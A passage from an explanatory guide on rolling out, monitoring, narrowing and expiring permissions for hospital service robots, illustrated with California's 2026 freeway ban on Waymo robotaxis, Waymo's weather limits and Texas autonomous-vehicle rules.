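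The hospital first runs a new permission in shadow mode, in which the robot logs what it would have accepted or refused under the new rule but still follows the old one. Next, one robot uses the new rule in the tunnels with an attendant beside it. The hospital then extends the rule to one ward during the day, and finally to the whole building. It keeps the previous rules ready so it can restore them within minutes.

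Time alone is a poor reason to move to the next stage. If the permission concerns handovers and the ward had only two in a month, a month without problems is weak evidence. The hospital sets a minimum number of relevant events for each stage, including some at night.

### What to watch and when to narrow

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refused commands | A sudden rise, or none at all | A badly placed limit, someone looking for a gap, or a check that no longer works |
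| Overrides | Reviewers find few of them justified | A faulty sensor or a convenient shortcut |
| Time to revoke a right | Any case over five seconds | A slow server or a robot that accepts expired passes |
| Unused permissions | No use in 90 days | A command nobody needs, or one reserved for emergencies |

A log with no refusals can mean that a check has failed, so each night a program sends every robot one forbidden command and looks for the refusal in the log. The hospital reports the slowest revocation time because an average would hide a single robot that took ten minutes. For comparison, when emergency officials close an area, the California DMV gives companies two minutes to direct their cars out of it, enough time for a car to travel a mile at 30 mph.

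The hospital removes most permissions that nobody uses. It keeps emergency commands but makes operators practise them, because a responder who last drove a robot a year ago may drive it badly.

It decides before the release what will make it withdraw or narrow a permission. If a drawer opens for the wrong person even once, the Unlock drawer permission is withdrawn from every robot. If a revocation takes more than five seconds, the Drive permission is withdrawn. The number of overrides varies by chance from month to month. If the average is three a month, eight or more would occur in only about 1% of months, so eight in a month starts a review.

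One duty manager can narrow a permission, but widening it again takes two people and a new test. The hospital also needs a plan for the work the robots stop doing. If no nurse is free to walk to the pharmacy, staff will soon look for a way round the restriction.

### How California took Waymo off its freeways

Waymo's freeway ban is a good example of a regulator narrowing a permission, and of what can go wrong after a fix. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo suspended freeway service in May 2026 after cars drove into construction sites. Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July.

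CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo robotaxis entered a closed construction area on Route 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred driverless Waymos from all California freeways on 11 November.

The restriction removed only one type of road from the permit, so the cars could continue on city streets. Under the April rules, a company may request a hearing on an immediate restriction within five days, and the department must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

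The return in July shows the risk in that last step. A replay of the Route 101 closure would show only that the cars can now handle that closure, so the department would learn more from closures the engineers hadn't seen, with different cones, lights and lane layouts. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo filed a new recall shortly after the ban and was still working on the remedy.

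Waymo's own restrictions have also proved too narrow. Its weather limits are only a rough substitute for detecting water on the road. In April, an empty car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph, and the company tightened those limits but kept the service running. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that Waymo suspended service in six cities in May, after videos showed two cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta.

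Texas is a weaker example of narrowing, despite the headline of EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the legislature passed the underlying law in 2025, so events in 2026 can't have prompted it. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed a state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. The department may restrict that authorisation only if operation has caused serious injury or is likely to, and it must also notify the company and give it time to correct the problem. This protects companies from hasty decisions, but a dangerous vehicle may stay on the road while the company corrects the problem.

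### How permissions creep

The machine's limits can grow gradually, just as an operator's collection of roles can. Suppose the hospital raises the robot's nudge speed by 10% every three months because operators find it slow. Each change seems too small to test. After two years, the speed has risen from 0.2 to 0.43 m/s, which is above the limit for Drive. At the robot's gentle braking rate, its braking distance has grown from 4 cm to 18 cm.

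To catch a large change made in small steps, the hospital compares each proposed limit with the one in the last fully tested version, not with last month's. California likewise measures its 15 mph allowance from the speed on the approved permit, so a company can't split a large increase into small ones.

Temporary permissions also cause permission creep. During building work, the hospital might let certified operators drive robots around a closed corridor for three weeks. If the permission remains after the corridor reopens, it does no visible harm, so nobody has a reason to look for it. The hospital therefore gives every temporary permission an end date that the robot enforces, and anyone who wants to keep the permission longer has to ask.
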